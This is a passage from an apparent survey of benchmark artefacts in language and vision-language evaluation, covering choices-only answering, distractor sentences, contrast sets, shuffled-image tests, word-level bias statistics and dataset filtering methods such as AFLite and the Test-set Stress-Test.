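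Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, found that how much models attend to the full input depends on the dataset. They took items that a model had labelled "must be true" or "must be false" and replaced the premise with one from a random other item. The correct label should then be "might be true", and a hand check of 50 MultiNLI items found that it was in every case. Twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, where a model given a random passage should decline to answer, models did so 98% to 99% of the time, even though models had done well on that dataset with part of the input missing.

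These results don't directly contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's, because Elazar and colleagues had to leave out SNLI. Its captions so often describe similar people that "might be true" was the correct label for a hypothesis paired with a random premise in only 70% of the cases they checked. A high rate on their test is also a modest achievement, because a model that only looks for shared words would detect that a random premise is unrelated to the hypothesis.

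One of their experiments shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model changes its answer when the premise is swapped. They added items with swapped premises to the training data of T5-large, a language model. The share of answers that the model changed after a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI items was 89.3% both before and after.

### Working out the missing question

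Answering correctly from part of the input may also take more skill than the word "shortcut" suggests. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models only the answer options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat a program that always picks the most common answer letter. They then tested three explanations for this result.

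A test for memorised answers showed the question but made the options useless, for instance by putting the correct answer in all four places. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models scored hardly better than they would have by always choosing the most common letter. This rules out memory of the exact item in its published order, but the test would not have detected a model that remembered the answer's wording.

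Next, they asked the models to judge each option as true or false on its own. If a model marked *k* options as true and the correct one was among them, it got 1/*k* of a point, which is what it would average by guessing among those options. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were apparently comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test did better with one option at a time. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of a single ending may be enough to show whether it is correct.

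The third explanation was that the models work out the missing question. The researchers had each model write a question to fit the choices, then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the choices-only test. When a random question from the benchmark replaced the model's own, accuracy was lower in 11 of 12 cases, so the models were using the questions they had written.

For LLaMA-2 on ARC, the researchers read 50 cases in which this method led to the right answer. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the model's question, and 18 of those 43 questions meant the same as the original. An inferred question is useful mainly when it means the same as the original, because a person answering the answerable questions that differed picked the benchmark's correct option only 29% of the time, barely above chance.

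This can't explain all of the success. Models often succeeded on different items in the plain test than with the two-step method, and the average agreement between the two was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) still calls it unclear how models do so well from the options alone.

### Reading the models' reasoning

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers a more direct view of how the models choose. In a 2025 study of 12 models by Balepur and colleagues, one researcher read 180 pieces of reasoning that models wrote when shown only the answer choices from ARC. Half led to correct answers and half to wrong ones. The researcher sorted the strategies into five types, and a second researcher independently labelled 20 of the pieces, with 93% agreement.

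| Strategy | Example from the models' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact | Needing energy to survive is a universal truth |
| Rule out false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Notice a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guess the question | It is probably about how to get reliable results |
| Use a superficial clue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

In one case the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model rated renewable resources as a more likely exam topic than metals and chose trees. The questions that models guessed matched the originals in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU when their answers were right, and in 9% and 13% when their answers were wrong.

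Balepur and colleagues regard only the superficial clues as a real problem, and found that these were more common in wrong answers on ARC, though not significantly so on MMLU. This view is generous to the other strategies, because noticing a pattern can mean picking the odd one out, which worked so well on TruthfulQA. In another of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose a glass bottle.

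The written reasoning may also not be what produced the answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks:

- models mostly kept the answers that they had given without reasoning
- GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked, more than 90% of the time
- when the researchers altered the options of 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one or adding "banana", the models always mentioned the change or switched their answer

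These checks show that the reasoning fits the answers and that models mention glaring oddities. They don't show that a model would mention a slight preference for the longest option, which it may not even be able to detect. The researchers treat the reasoning as "soft evidence", which seems fair.

The high match rates have a similar weakness. If a model picks "trees" for a bad reason and then looks for a question to justify it, the question about renewable resources is still the obvious choice. We would therefore expect a matching question both from a model that inferred the question first and from one that chose the answer first.

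On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R, when answering without reasoning, scored about as well from the answer options alone as they did with the question included. Their full scores could therefore have come mostly from the options. With reasoning, the gap between the two scores was noticeably wider.

### A detector that forgives inferred questions

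Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turned this distinction into an automatic test. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answer an item from its options and then guess the original question. The detector reports a shortcut if two conditions hold:

1. The models choose the correct option without the question.
2. The question they guess doesn't mean the same as the original.

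A majority of the three models decides. GPT-5 judges whether two questions match, and it agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items. Two people agreed with each other on 84% of a sample of 50. Calling every item free of shortcuts would have agreed with the labels 64% of the time, so the judge is useful. However, the people were asked only whether the two questions matched, so their labels support the second condition. They can't show that items that meet both conditions contain a shortcut, or that the others don't.

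The second condition makes an enormous difference to the results. These are the percentages for five of the 12 benchmarks in the study.

| Benchmark | Correct from the options alone | Reported as having a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 88 | 20 |
| TruthfulQA | 83 | 6 |
| ARC | 55 | 6 |
| MMLU | 49 | 9 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22 | 20 |

*BenchMarker* treats the drop from 83% to 6% on TruthfulQA as a sign that choices-only accuracy greatly overstates the problem, but TruthfulQA is a poor example for this argument. Almost anyone could guess the question from the options on its item about staring at a reflection in a lake. But the correct option is also the odd one out, and a model could choose it for that reason. The detector would still clear the item, because the models guess the question after they have answered. TurnTrout's two rules work without an inferred question,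 and the detector's second condition doesn't remove the patterns they rely on.

AQuA has the opposite problem. Its options are mostly numbers, and nobody could reconstruct an algebra problem from them, so nearly every correct guess counts as a shortcut. With five options, a single guesser would be right 20% of the time by chance, so many of these "shortcuts" are probably luck.

Models' scores on the complete items suggest the same. If the reported items had shortcuts that models used, models should score higher on them than on the rest, but ten models averaged 77% on both groups. The models averaged 84.5% on items that could be answered from the options for any reason, and 69.0% on the others. Some of that gap may come from clues, but easy items are also easier to guess.

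### Memory as an explanation

A model that reconstructs the question may be recalling an item from its training data. The 2025 study found no inferred question that matched the original word for word, but its researchers say they can't rule out leakage. A model can remember the gist of an item without its wording. *BenchMarker* used a web search and found copies of 47% of TruthfulQA's questions and 45% of MMLU's.

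Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models answered 88% of PIQA's questions and 84% of HellaSwag's from the options alone, where guessing would give 50% and 25%, but the search found copies of only 5% of PIQA's questions and almost none of HellaSwag's. However, the search misses many copies, and a model could have trained on a downloaded dataset that no search engine shows.

### Rankings and the gaps between models

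Even if clues raise every model's score, they may not change which model comes first. When *BenchMarker* removed the items with reported shortcuts, its ten models stayed in the same order, as they did when it removed an equal number of items at random. Only about 12% of the items were reported, so this is weak evidence about how the order would change without the much larger group of items that models could answer from the options alone.

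Balepur and Rudinger (2024) ran a stronger test in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* From six sets of science and common-sense questions, they assembled 820 questions in pairs that share the same two options but have different answers. For example, both questions might offer "the sun" and "the rain", with the sun correct for one and the rain for the other. A model that ignores the question gets at most half of these right, so any model that owed its rank to the options should drop in rank.

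None of the 12 models fell far. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.88 or 0.91, depending on the number of examples in the prompt. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Twelve models form 66 pairs, so these values mean only three or four pairs changed order. This is good evidence that no model relied on the options much more than the others. It can't show that the scores are sound, because the order would also stay the same if every model relied on the options equally.

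The answer options can affect the gaps between models without changing their order. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models, a larger and a smaller one from each of six developers, on questions from three medical benchmarks with and without the options. On average, removing the options lowered accuracy by 31.3 points and widened the larger models' lead from 10.1 points to 13.4.

Lucky guesses can't explain all of the 31.3 points. A model that knows a share *x* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest gains (1 − *x*)/4, or at most 25 points. The options must have helped in other ways, unless the free-form answers were graded too strictly. But much of that help may be legitimate, since a doctor who can't recall a diagnosis may well recognise it in a list.

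### What the item was meant to test

If a model infers the question from its options, without memory or superficial clues, whether the item has failed depends on its purpose. To choose trees over oil, coal and aluminium, for example, the model has to know which resources are renewable. If the item is meant to test that knowledge, it has partly succeeded, although the model also needed a sense of what examiners tend to ask.

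If the item is meant to test whether a model understands the question it is given, the same success is no evidence that it does. An examiner could have used those four options to ask which one is a metal, and a model that answered the most likely question instead would have been wrong. The defence is weakest for benchmarks about passages and images. A model that infers both the question and the answer from the options may have reasoned impressively, but it has not used the passage or image.

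## Tests that change the passage, question or image

Srikanth and Rudinger's test with rewritten premises is one of a wider group in which researchers change part of an item and check whether the system's answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same.

Take the question of when the Ostrey school opened. If a researcher changes "1874" to "1869" in the passage, the right answer changes too, and a system that still answers "1874" has ignored the passage. If the researcher instead adds a sentence about a mill that opened in 1902, the right answer stays the same, and a system that switches to "1902" has not connected the date with the school. The program that always returns the first four-digit number passes the first test and fails the second only if the sentence about the mill comes first, so the result depends heavily on the edit.

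Researchers use the same logic when they remove the supporting facts behind a multi-hop question or alter the snippets that a search engine returns.

### Distracting sentences

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence, made from the question, to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. One question was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

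1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with their opposites. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. Here the fake is "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
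4. Five online workers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

In another example, the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. BiDAF correctly answered John Elway until the researchers added that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. It then answered Jeff Dean.

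The milder version of the test adds one approved sentence at random. The harsher version tries all the approved sentences, up to five per question, and counts the system's worst answer. The table shows F1 scores for both versions, and the scores that *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) reports for two later models.

| | Original paragraph | One random sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
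| Average of 16 systems, 2017 | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| ReasoNet, 2017 | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 |
| BERT, 2018 | 87 | 72 | 64 |
| XLNet, 2019 | 89 | 77 | 69 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People lost 13 points on the harsher test mainly because it counts the worst of several attempts, so occasional mistakes lower the score. Only 27% of their new mistakes came from the added sentence, which resembled the question, compared with 97% for the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely. These systems also did better when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph, as a system that matches words would.

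Training on such sentences raised BiDAF's score on the harsher test from 34.8 to 70.4, but the procedure introduced new artefacts. The added sentence always came last, and each type of answer had only one fake, so a fake person was usually Jeff Dean. When Jia and Liang put the sentence first and used other fakes, the retrained model scored 39.2, only about five points more than BiDAF without the extra training.

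These results are outdated. The systems of 2017 had learned the task from SQuAD alone, without the broad training on text that later models received, and Bowman complains that many papers cite their failures as if they applied to current models. By 2019, XLNet made only about half as many errors as ReasoNet. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that ELECTRA-base, a small language model, got 88.4% exact match with the misleading sentences, close to its 90.0% on ordinary SQuAD. However, the model had been trained on examples of the same edit, so it may have learned to handle this edit and little else, as BiDAF did.

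Misleading more capable models takes subtler distractions. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, had GPT-4 write misleading sentences for SQuAD passages and reword the text around the answer so that it shared fewer words with the question. GPT-4's own score fell from 87.4 to 69.8 F1. As a control, they had GPT-4 extend the passage and rephrase the answer sentence without trying to mislead. Its score was then 79.2, so nearly half of the drop may come from the editing itself. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), four invented but plausible paragraphs lowered GPT-4's score on multi-hop questions from 91.1 to 77.0 F1.

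Distractions also affect models that reason before answering. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distracting text lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, from 94.0% to 60.5% on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Reasoning can even make the effect of a distraction worse. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that reasoning models generally mentioned irrelevant details in images more often than the models they were based on, and did so more often in their wrong answers.

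### Contrast sets and paired scores

An added sentence tests whether the answer stays the same. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) instead uses small edits that change the right answer. An item's edited versions form its contrast set. In NLVR2, for example, a system judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One sentence says that two chow dogs of similar colour are face to face, and changing "two" to "three" makes it false. In DROP, a reading benchmark that involves counting and arithmetic, the researchers swapped the dates of events or changed "shortest" to "longest".

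Such an edit keeps most of the wording, so a clue that pointed to the right answer now points to a wrong one. The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well, usually because they had made them. They did not look at models' answers while editing, to avoid tailoring the items to one model's faults. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

Researchers can score contrast sets by the strict rule used for the paired clip-art scenes, giving credit only when a system gets every version right. If each yes/no item has one edited version with the opposite answer, a system that ignores the edited part scores 50% per item and 0% per pair. A system that guesses at random also scores 50% per item but gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the pairs right, a difference that per-item accuracy does not show. In general, a system with an accuracy of *a* per item can score anywhere from 2*a* − 1 (or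 zero, if that is negative) to *a* per pair. For example, a system with 75% accuracy per item can score anywhere from 50% to 75% per pair.

A perfect pair score is possible on at least some tasks. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), which applies paired scoring to detecting misogyny in mixed Hindi and English text, a strong language model with a suitable prompt achieved a perfect score.

The table shows four of Gardner and colleagues' ten datasets. Quoref has questions about what names and pronouns refer to, and BoolQ has yes/no questions about passages. The scores are percentages, except the DROP and Quoref scores on the original and edited items, which are F1.

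| Dataset | System | Edited versions per set | Original items | Edited items | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | LXMERT | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | MTMSN | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

The scores in the last column are low partly because a system has to be right several times. If LXMERT's successes on an NLVR2 item and two edited versions were independent, it would get all three right about 29% of the time (0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611), close to its actual score. Its 61.1% accuracy on the edited items is stronger evidence of a problem, because guessing gives 50%.

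The balanced image pairs in VQA v2 use the same idea. *NaturalBench* (2024) extends it to two photographs and two questions per item, chosen so that the answer changes when either the photograph or the question changes. Its strictest score, described in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024), requires all four answers to be right. A system that ignores either the photograph or the question gets zero, and random guessing on yes/no questions succeeds one time in 16 on average. People answered more than 90% correctly.

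### Blank and shuffled images

Researchers can also test whether a model uses an image by swapping it for the wrong one. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put 400 questions from four medical benchmarks to three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small image model. One was the original, one had further training on medical questions without images, and one had further training on medical questions with images. Each model saw each question with the real image, with a plain grey one, and with a random image from the same benchmark, which they call a shuffled image. They used two main measures:

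- visual reliance = accuracy with real images − accuracy with shuffled images
- image sensitivity = share of answers that change when the image is shuffled

They also counted responses that made a visual claim, meaning that the reasoning described the image in words such as "visible" or "irregular" and added something not in the question. The last two columns of the table show shares of all responses.

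| Model | Accuracy, real images | Visual reliance | Image sensitivity | Makes a visual claim | Makes a claim but keeps its answer when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% | 68% | 38% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% | 74% | 40% |
| Trained on images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% | 70% | 43% |

With grey images, the three models kept about four fifths of their accuracy, though this includes lucky guesses. On PathVQA, which asks about microscope images, the original model scored 62% with both real and shuffled images.

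Zafar and colleagues call the responses in the last column "hallucinated visual reasoning". These responses make up more than half of those with a visual claim. But this measure doesn't check the claim against the image, so the model may have described the image correctly and then answered for some other reason.

The image-trained model kept 60.2% of its answers when the images were shuffled. The researchers also conclude that it ignored the image in all of those cases, which is too strong. One question asks whether the liver is normal, and if the shuffled image also shows a normal liver, even a perfect reader would give the same answer. On yes/no questions with evenly split answers, such a reader would change only about half of its answers.

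On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the image-trained model had higher visual reliance than the original (17 points against 9) but lower sensitivity (29% against 43%). Zafar and colleagues suggest that it had learned better text shortcuts. But the text is the same with either image, so text shortcuts alone can't produce different results for the two images. The model may have changed its answer less often, with more of the changes justified by the change of image. With only 100 questions per benchmark, chance could also explain much of the difference between the models.

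Larger models rely on images much more on some benchmarks than on others. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) removed the images from two sets of medical questions and tested six models, including GPT-5. Scores dropped sharply on the questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but stayed fairly stable on those from *JAMA*, another medical journal.

### Unnatural text and harder questions

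A system may fail on an edited item because the edit made the text odd or the question harder. Ho and colleagues list 15 ways of editing reading items and judge that only six of them, not including contrast sets, produce text that could occur in the real world.

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used real Wikipedia edits instead of artificial ones. They replaced benchmark passages with revised versions of the same paragraphs and kept only questions whose reference answers still appeared in the text. On SQuAD, 16 models of BERT's general type lost less than 2% of their scores overall, so ordinary edits rarely cause errors even in older models. The researchers then tested newer models on the edited items that had caused failures. GPT-4o scored 93.2% with the original passages and 85.9% with the edited ones.

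GPT-4o's seven-point drop is hard to interpret. Human checkers reviewed 210 edited passages on which at least one of the older models had failed, and found that 14% no longer supported the reference answer. If the items given to GPT-4o had a similar share of faults, these could explain much of the drop.

Gardner and colleagues checked whether contrast sets are harder by answering samples from four datasets themselves, excluding anyone who had written the items. On three of the datasets, they scored at most three points lower on the edited items than on the originals. On Quoref, their score fell from 95.2 on the original items to 88.4 on the edited ones, while the model's fell from 70.5 to 55.4. The Quoref edits probably made the questions harder, but not by enough to explain the model's whole drop.

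### Natural questions on which a shortcut fails

An edit can expose only the shortcuts it disrupts. Gardner and colleagues accept that a model can pass a contrast set and still have faults, although failing one does show a fault.

Researchers can also test for a shortcut by sorting a benchmark's existing questions instead of editing them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, did this for five shortcuts on SQuAD, including matching keywords and choosing an answer of the expected type. For each shortcut, they separated the questions it can solve from those it can't, and measured how much lower a model's accuracy was on the second group. This avoids the objection about unnatural text, but the second group may still be harder for other reasons. The method also works only for shortcuts that someone has already identified.

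They ranked ten models by their average drop and compared this with the models' rankings on other datasets, which are commonly used to check whether a skill carries over. The ranking on Natural Questions was almost unrelated to reliance on shortcuts, with a Kendall's tau of 0.09. Even the ordinary SQuAD ranking was a much better guide, at 0.70. These figures are rough with only ten models, but a plausible reason for the poor match is that the same shortcuts can raise scores on the other datasets, so a good score there may not show that a skill carries over. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on TriviaQA instead of SQuAD, its average drop on the questions that defeat a shortcut rose from about 3% to 15%.

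## Finding and repairing exploitable questions

A partial-input score describes a whole benchmark. To repair the benchmark, its makers must know which questions to change, which takes a score for each question or at least for each clue. A single correct guess could be luck, so a useful score combines many predictions or uses the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer.

### Words that should carry no information

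Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from a strict definition. In a competency problem, no simple feature of an item predicts the answer on its own. If there are two equally common answers, then for every feature *x*, such as the presence of a particular word,

p(answer | x) = 0.5

One example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, so a program that only has to sort reviews into positive and negative should use it. But "amazing" can also follow a negation or be sarcastic. A test of whether a machine understands reviews should include enough of these cases to make the word useless by itself.

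They also model how people's habits bias a dataset. Suppose a writer discards, with probability *r*, each item they think of that pairs a word with the less expected answer. The expected answer then goes with that word in 1/(2 − *r*) of cases. If writers discard one in five such items, the share rises from 50% to about 56%, and collecting more items in the same way doesn't lower it.

To detect this, the researchers calculate for each word

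z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where *n* is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without a clue. SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. They tested about 28,000 words and made the threshold strict enough to keep the chance of even one false alarm at about 1%, which requires a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times has to go with one label about 57% of the time to cross it. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

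Earlier searches mostly looked for words that point strongly to one label, such as "nobody". This test also flags "for" and "to", which appear slightly too often with "might be true", and "there" and "near", which do so with "must be true". To see whether a model had learned such clues, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. For each label, the 50 words with the highest *z* raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 points more than the 50 with the lowest. This is only rough evidence about faint clues, because the top 50 may include strong ones and a one-word input is very different from a normal item.

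The researchers also conclude that larger datasets have more artefacts, but the number of flagged words is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. Far fewer words crossed the threshold in a random quarter of SNLI than in the full dataset, although the clues in the quarter are about as strong and only harder to detect. Also, not every flagged word is a fault. In a grammar task, the test flagged the combination of "have" and "of", where the rules of grammar nearly determine the answer.

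The theory implies that people who edit items, such as the makers of contrast sets, should change the correct answer about half the time, whichever words they edit. For the typical word in the edited BoolQ questions, the answer had changed 43% of the time, and almost all the single-word clues disappeared. In IMDb, a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, so any word left in place now went with the opposite label, and the edited reviews had about as many clues as the originals.

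### Dropping the most predictable items

The word test misses any clue more complex than a word. AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of common-sense puzzles, scores whole items, and nobody has to say what the clue is. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset, then set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
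2. Split the remaining items at random, train a simple classifier on one part, and have it predict the answers in the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each item a score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, as long as they are above a threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until too few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

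If an item was held out in 50 splits and the classifiers got it right in 46, its score is 0.92. Only the first step needs a large model, so the later rounds take little compute. For *WinoGrande*, that first step used up 6,000 of about 53,000 puzzles.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested the method on SNLI. The table gives accuracy in percent.

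| | Full dataset | Random subset for training | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

Having less training data lowered RoBERTa's score by only about four points, so most of the 30-point drop is due to which items AFLite removed. The repeated rounds of filtering also contributed to the drop. When the researchers deleted the same number of items in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%.

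Clues can't account for the whole drop. AFLite's classifiers use the complete item, so an item can get a high score because it contains a clue or because it is easy to understand. People's accuracy also fell by ten points, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the method may remove genuinely easy items. RoBERTa had also supplied the numbers in step 1, so the remaining items were ones it found hard. When an older and weaker model supplied the numbers instead, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the remaining items.

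The same ambiguity appears in a question-answering task, QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a SQuAD question. Filtering with AFLite lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.7% to 77.7%, but the model's accuracy without the question fell only from 63.9% to 59.4%. Most of what AFLite removed was therefore predictable only from the question and sentence together. The model may have relied on words shared by the two, which partial-input tests miss, or the questions may have been easy.

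Tests on other datasets are better evidence that AFLite removes clues. HANS contains hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but don't follow from the premise. On those that repeat consecutive words from the premise, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 19.6% after training on 182,000 items chosen at random, and 46.3% after training on 182,000 items chosen by AFLite with milder filtering. But the filtered data didn't improve every result. On another test's items that require general knowledge, RoBERTa did best after training on the random subset.

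### Training on the test set

AFLite was designed for datasets with many training items, but most image and video benchmarks have only a test set. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a check for these benchmarks, the Test-set Stress-Test, in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. The deliberately provocative title is advice for people about to release a benchmark, who would train a model on the test set only to find the benchmark's faults.

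They divide the questions at random into five groups, or folds. They train Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model, on the questions, options and answers in four folds, then have it answer the questions in the fifth without the images. They repeat this for each fold, so every question gets an answer from a model that never trained on it. Each question *x* gets a score s(x). For multiple-choice questions, this is the probability the model assigns to the correct option. For questions with a numerical answer, it is partial credit based on how close the model came. The benchmark's score is the average of s(x).

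A high score could come from what Qwen2-7B knew already, so the researchers also score the same model without this training and subtract:

gain = average s(x) after training − average s(x) before training

The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes on one GPU for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench, which are about the layout and contents of rooms shown on video. CV-Bench has similar questions about images. Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates. MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, has college-level questions, and Video-MME covers videos more generally. The table compares these benchmarks, with GPT-4o's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in the last column.

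| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

VSI-Bench does worse than MMMU on the stress test, although an ordinary blind test with GPT-4o would rank MMMU the worst of the four benchmarks and VSI-Bench the best. MMMU questions can often be answered from general knowledge, but knowing some of the answers helps little with the others. VSI-Bench requires little prior knowledge, but its answers follow patterns that a model can learn from a few thousand examples. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is the answer in none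 of the 42 that mention one.

The researchers' comparison of three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that accepts images and video, also supports this reading. A larger language model raised the blind score on MMMU but made no difference on VSI-Bench.

Choosing rooms with more varied numbers of objects could rebalance the answers in VSI-Bench. Rebalancing would do little for MMMU, which needs questions that models can't answer from knowledge alone.

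MMMU's questions may still contain patterns, despite the gain near zero. The model had only about 700 questions to learn from in each round, spread over many subjects, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench. The gain on MMMU is 5.4 points if it is measured by counting correct answers instead of averaging probabilities. The CV-Bench figure is uncertain too, because before training, Qwen2-7B often replied with a word instead of an option letter. The researchers gave these replies credit for a random guess. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain to 18.4 points, but part of that would come from learning the answer format.

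Random folds put some questions about a room in training and others in testing, which could also have helped the model. When Brown and colleagues kept each room's questions in the same fold, the gain on VSI-Bench was still 17.0 points.

A second version of the test shows which clues matter by using a random forest, a collection of decision trees, with features such as the average size of each kind of object in the training folds. For questions about an object's size, that average accounted for nearly all of the forest's success. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without watching the video. Ceiling lights vary much more, with an average of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm.

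### What pruning gains and costs

Brown and colleagues then tried to repair VSI-Bench by deleting questions. Their best result came from filters they wrote by hand for each question type, using statistics such as how close an object is to the average size of its kind. These filters removed 2,768 questions, or 54%. The team measured the effect with LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on 10,000 questions from the same templates.

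The model's score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The filters targeted questions that a model can answer from statistics, so some drop in the score without the video was inevitable. The gap between the two scores is a better measure, and it grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average.

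The deleted questions had also made training look more useful than it was. On the full benchmark, training on the 10,000 questions raised the model's score by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 without it. On the remaining questions, it raised the score by 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without it.

An automated method did less well. It follows AFLite's loop, repeatedly deleting the questions with the highest s(x), then training and scoring again. When it removed the same share of questions, the gap was 14.1 to 14.7 points. On MMMU, deleting the 100 questions with the largest gains had no more effect than random removal, as expected if there were few patterns to find.

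Even the hand-written filters changed the gap by only −0.5 to +2.2 points for five of the seven video models tested. The two models with larger changes had the highest blind scores before filtering. Models that have not learned the patterns lose little when the questions containing them are removed.

The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. The remaining 2,362 questions therefore test a different mix of skills, so the researchers released them as a separate benchmark. Deleting predictable answers can also create a new pattern. If "2" is the usual answer and a filter removes most questions with that answer, a model can raise its score by avoiding "2", much as models could on VQA-CP by avoiding common answers. The researchers did not rerun the stress test on the remaining questions.

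The model used to select questions for removal also makes a large difference. In one comparison, the language model flagged 200 questions and the random forest 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. Two random lists of these lengths would share about 39. The lists used somewhat different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a benchmark maker can't treat either list as the set of faulty questions.

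### Filtering with blind models

A simpler repair is to delete questions that text-only models can answer, as in B-Clean. According to Brown and colleagues, MMStar, another benchmark of questions about images, was built by excluding candidate questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then choosing the final set by hand. Without the images, Qwen2-7B scores 24.2 on MMStar, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

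It does almost as badly on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, scoring 25.5, although nobody had filtered those. Both benchmarks would therefore have passed a blind test of an untrained model. The difference between them appears only after training on the other folds, which raises the score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

MMMU-Pro also began by removing MMMU questions that text-only models could answer. But GPT-5.1 could still answer almost half of MMMU-Pro without the images, so later models may still be able to answer questions that earlier models could not answer from text alone. The filter also left clues that a model could learn from the options alone.

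### Several questions with the same options

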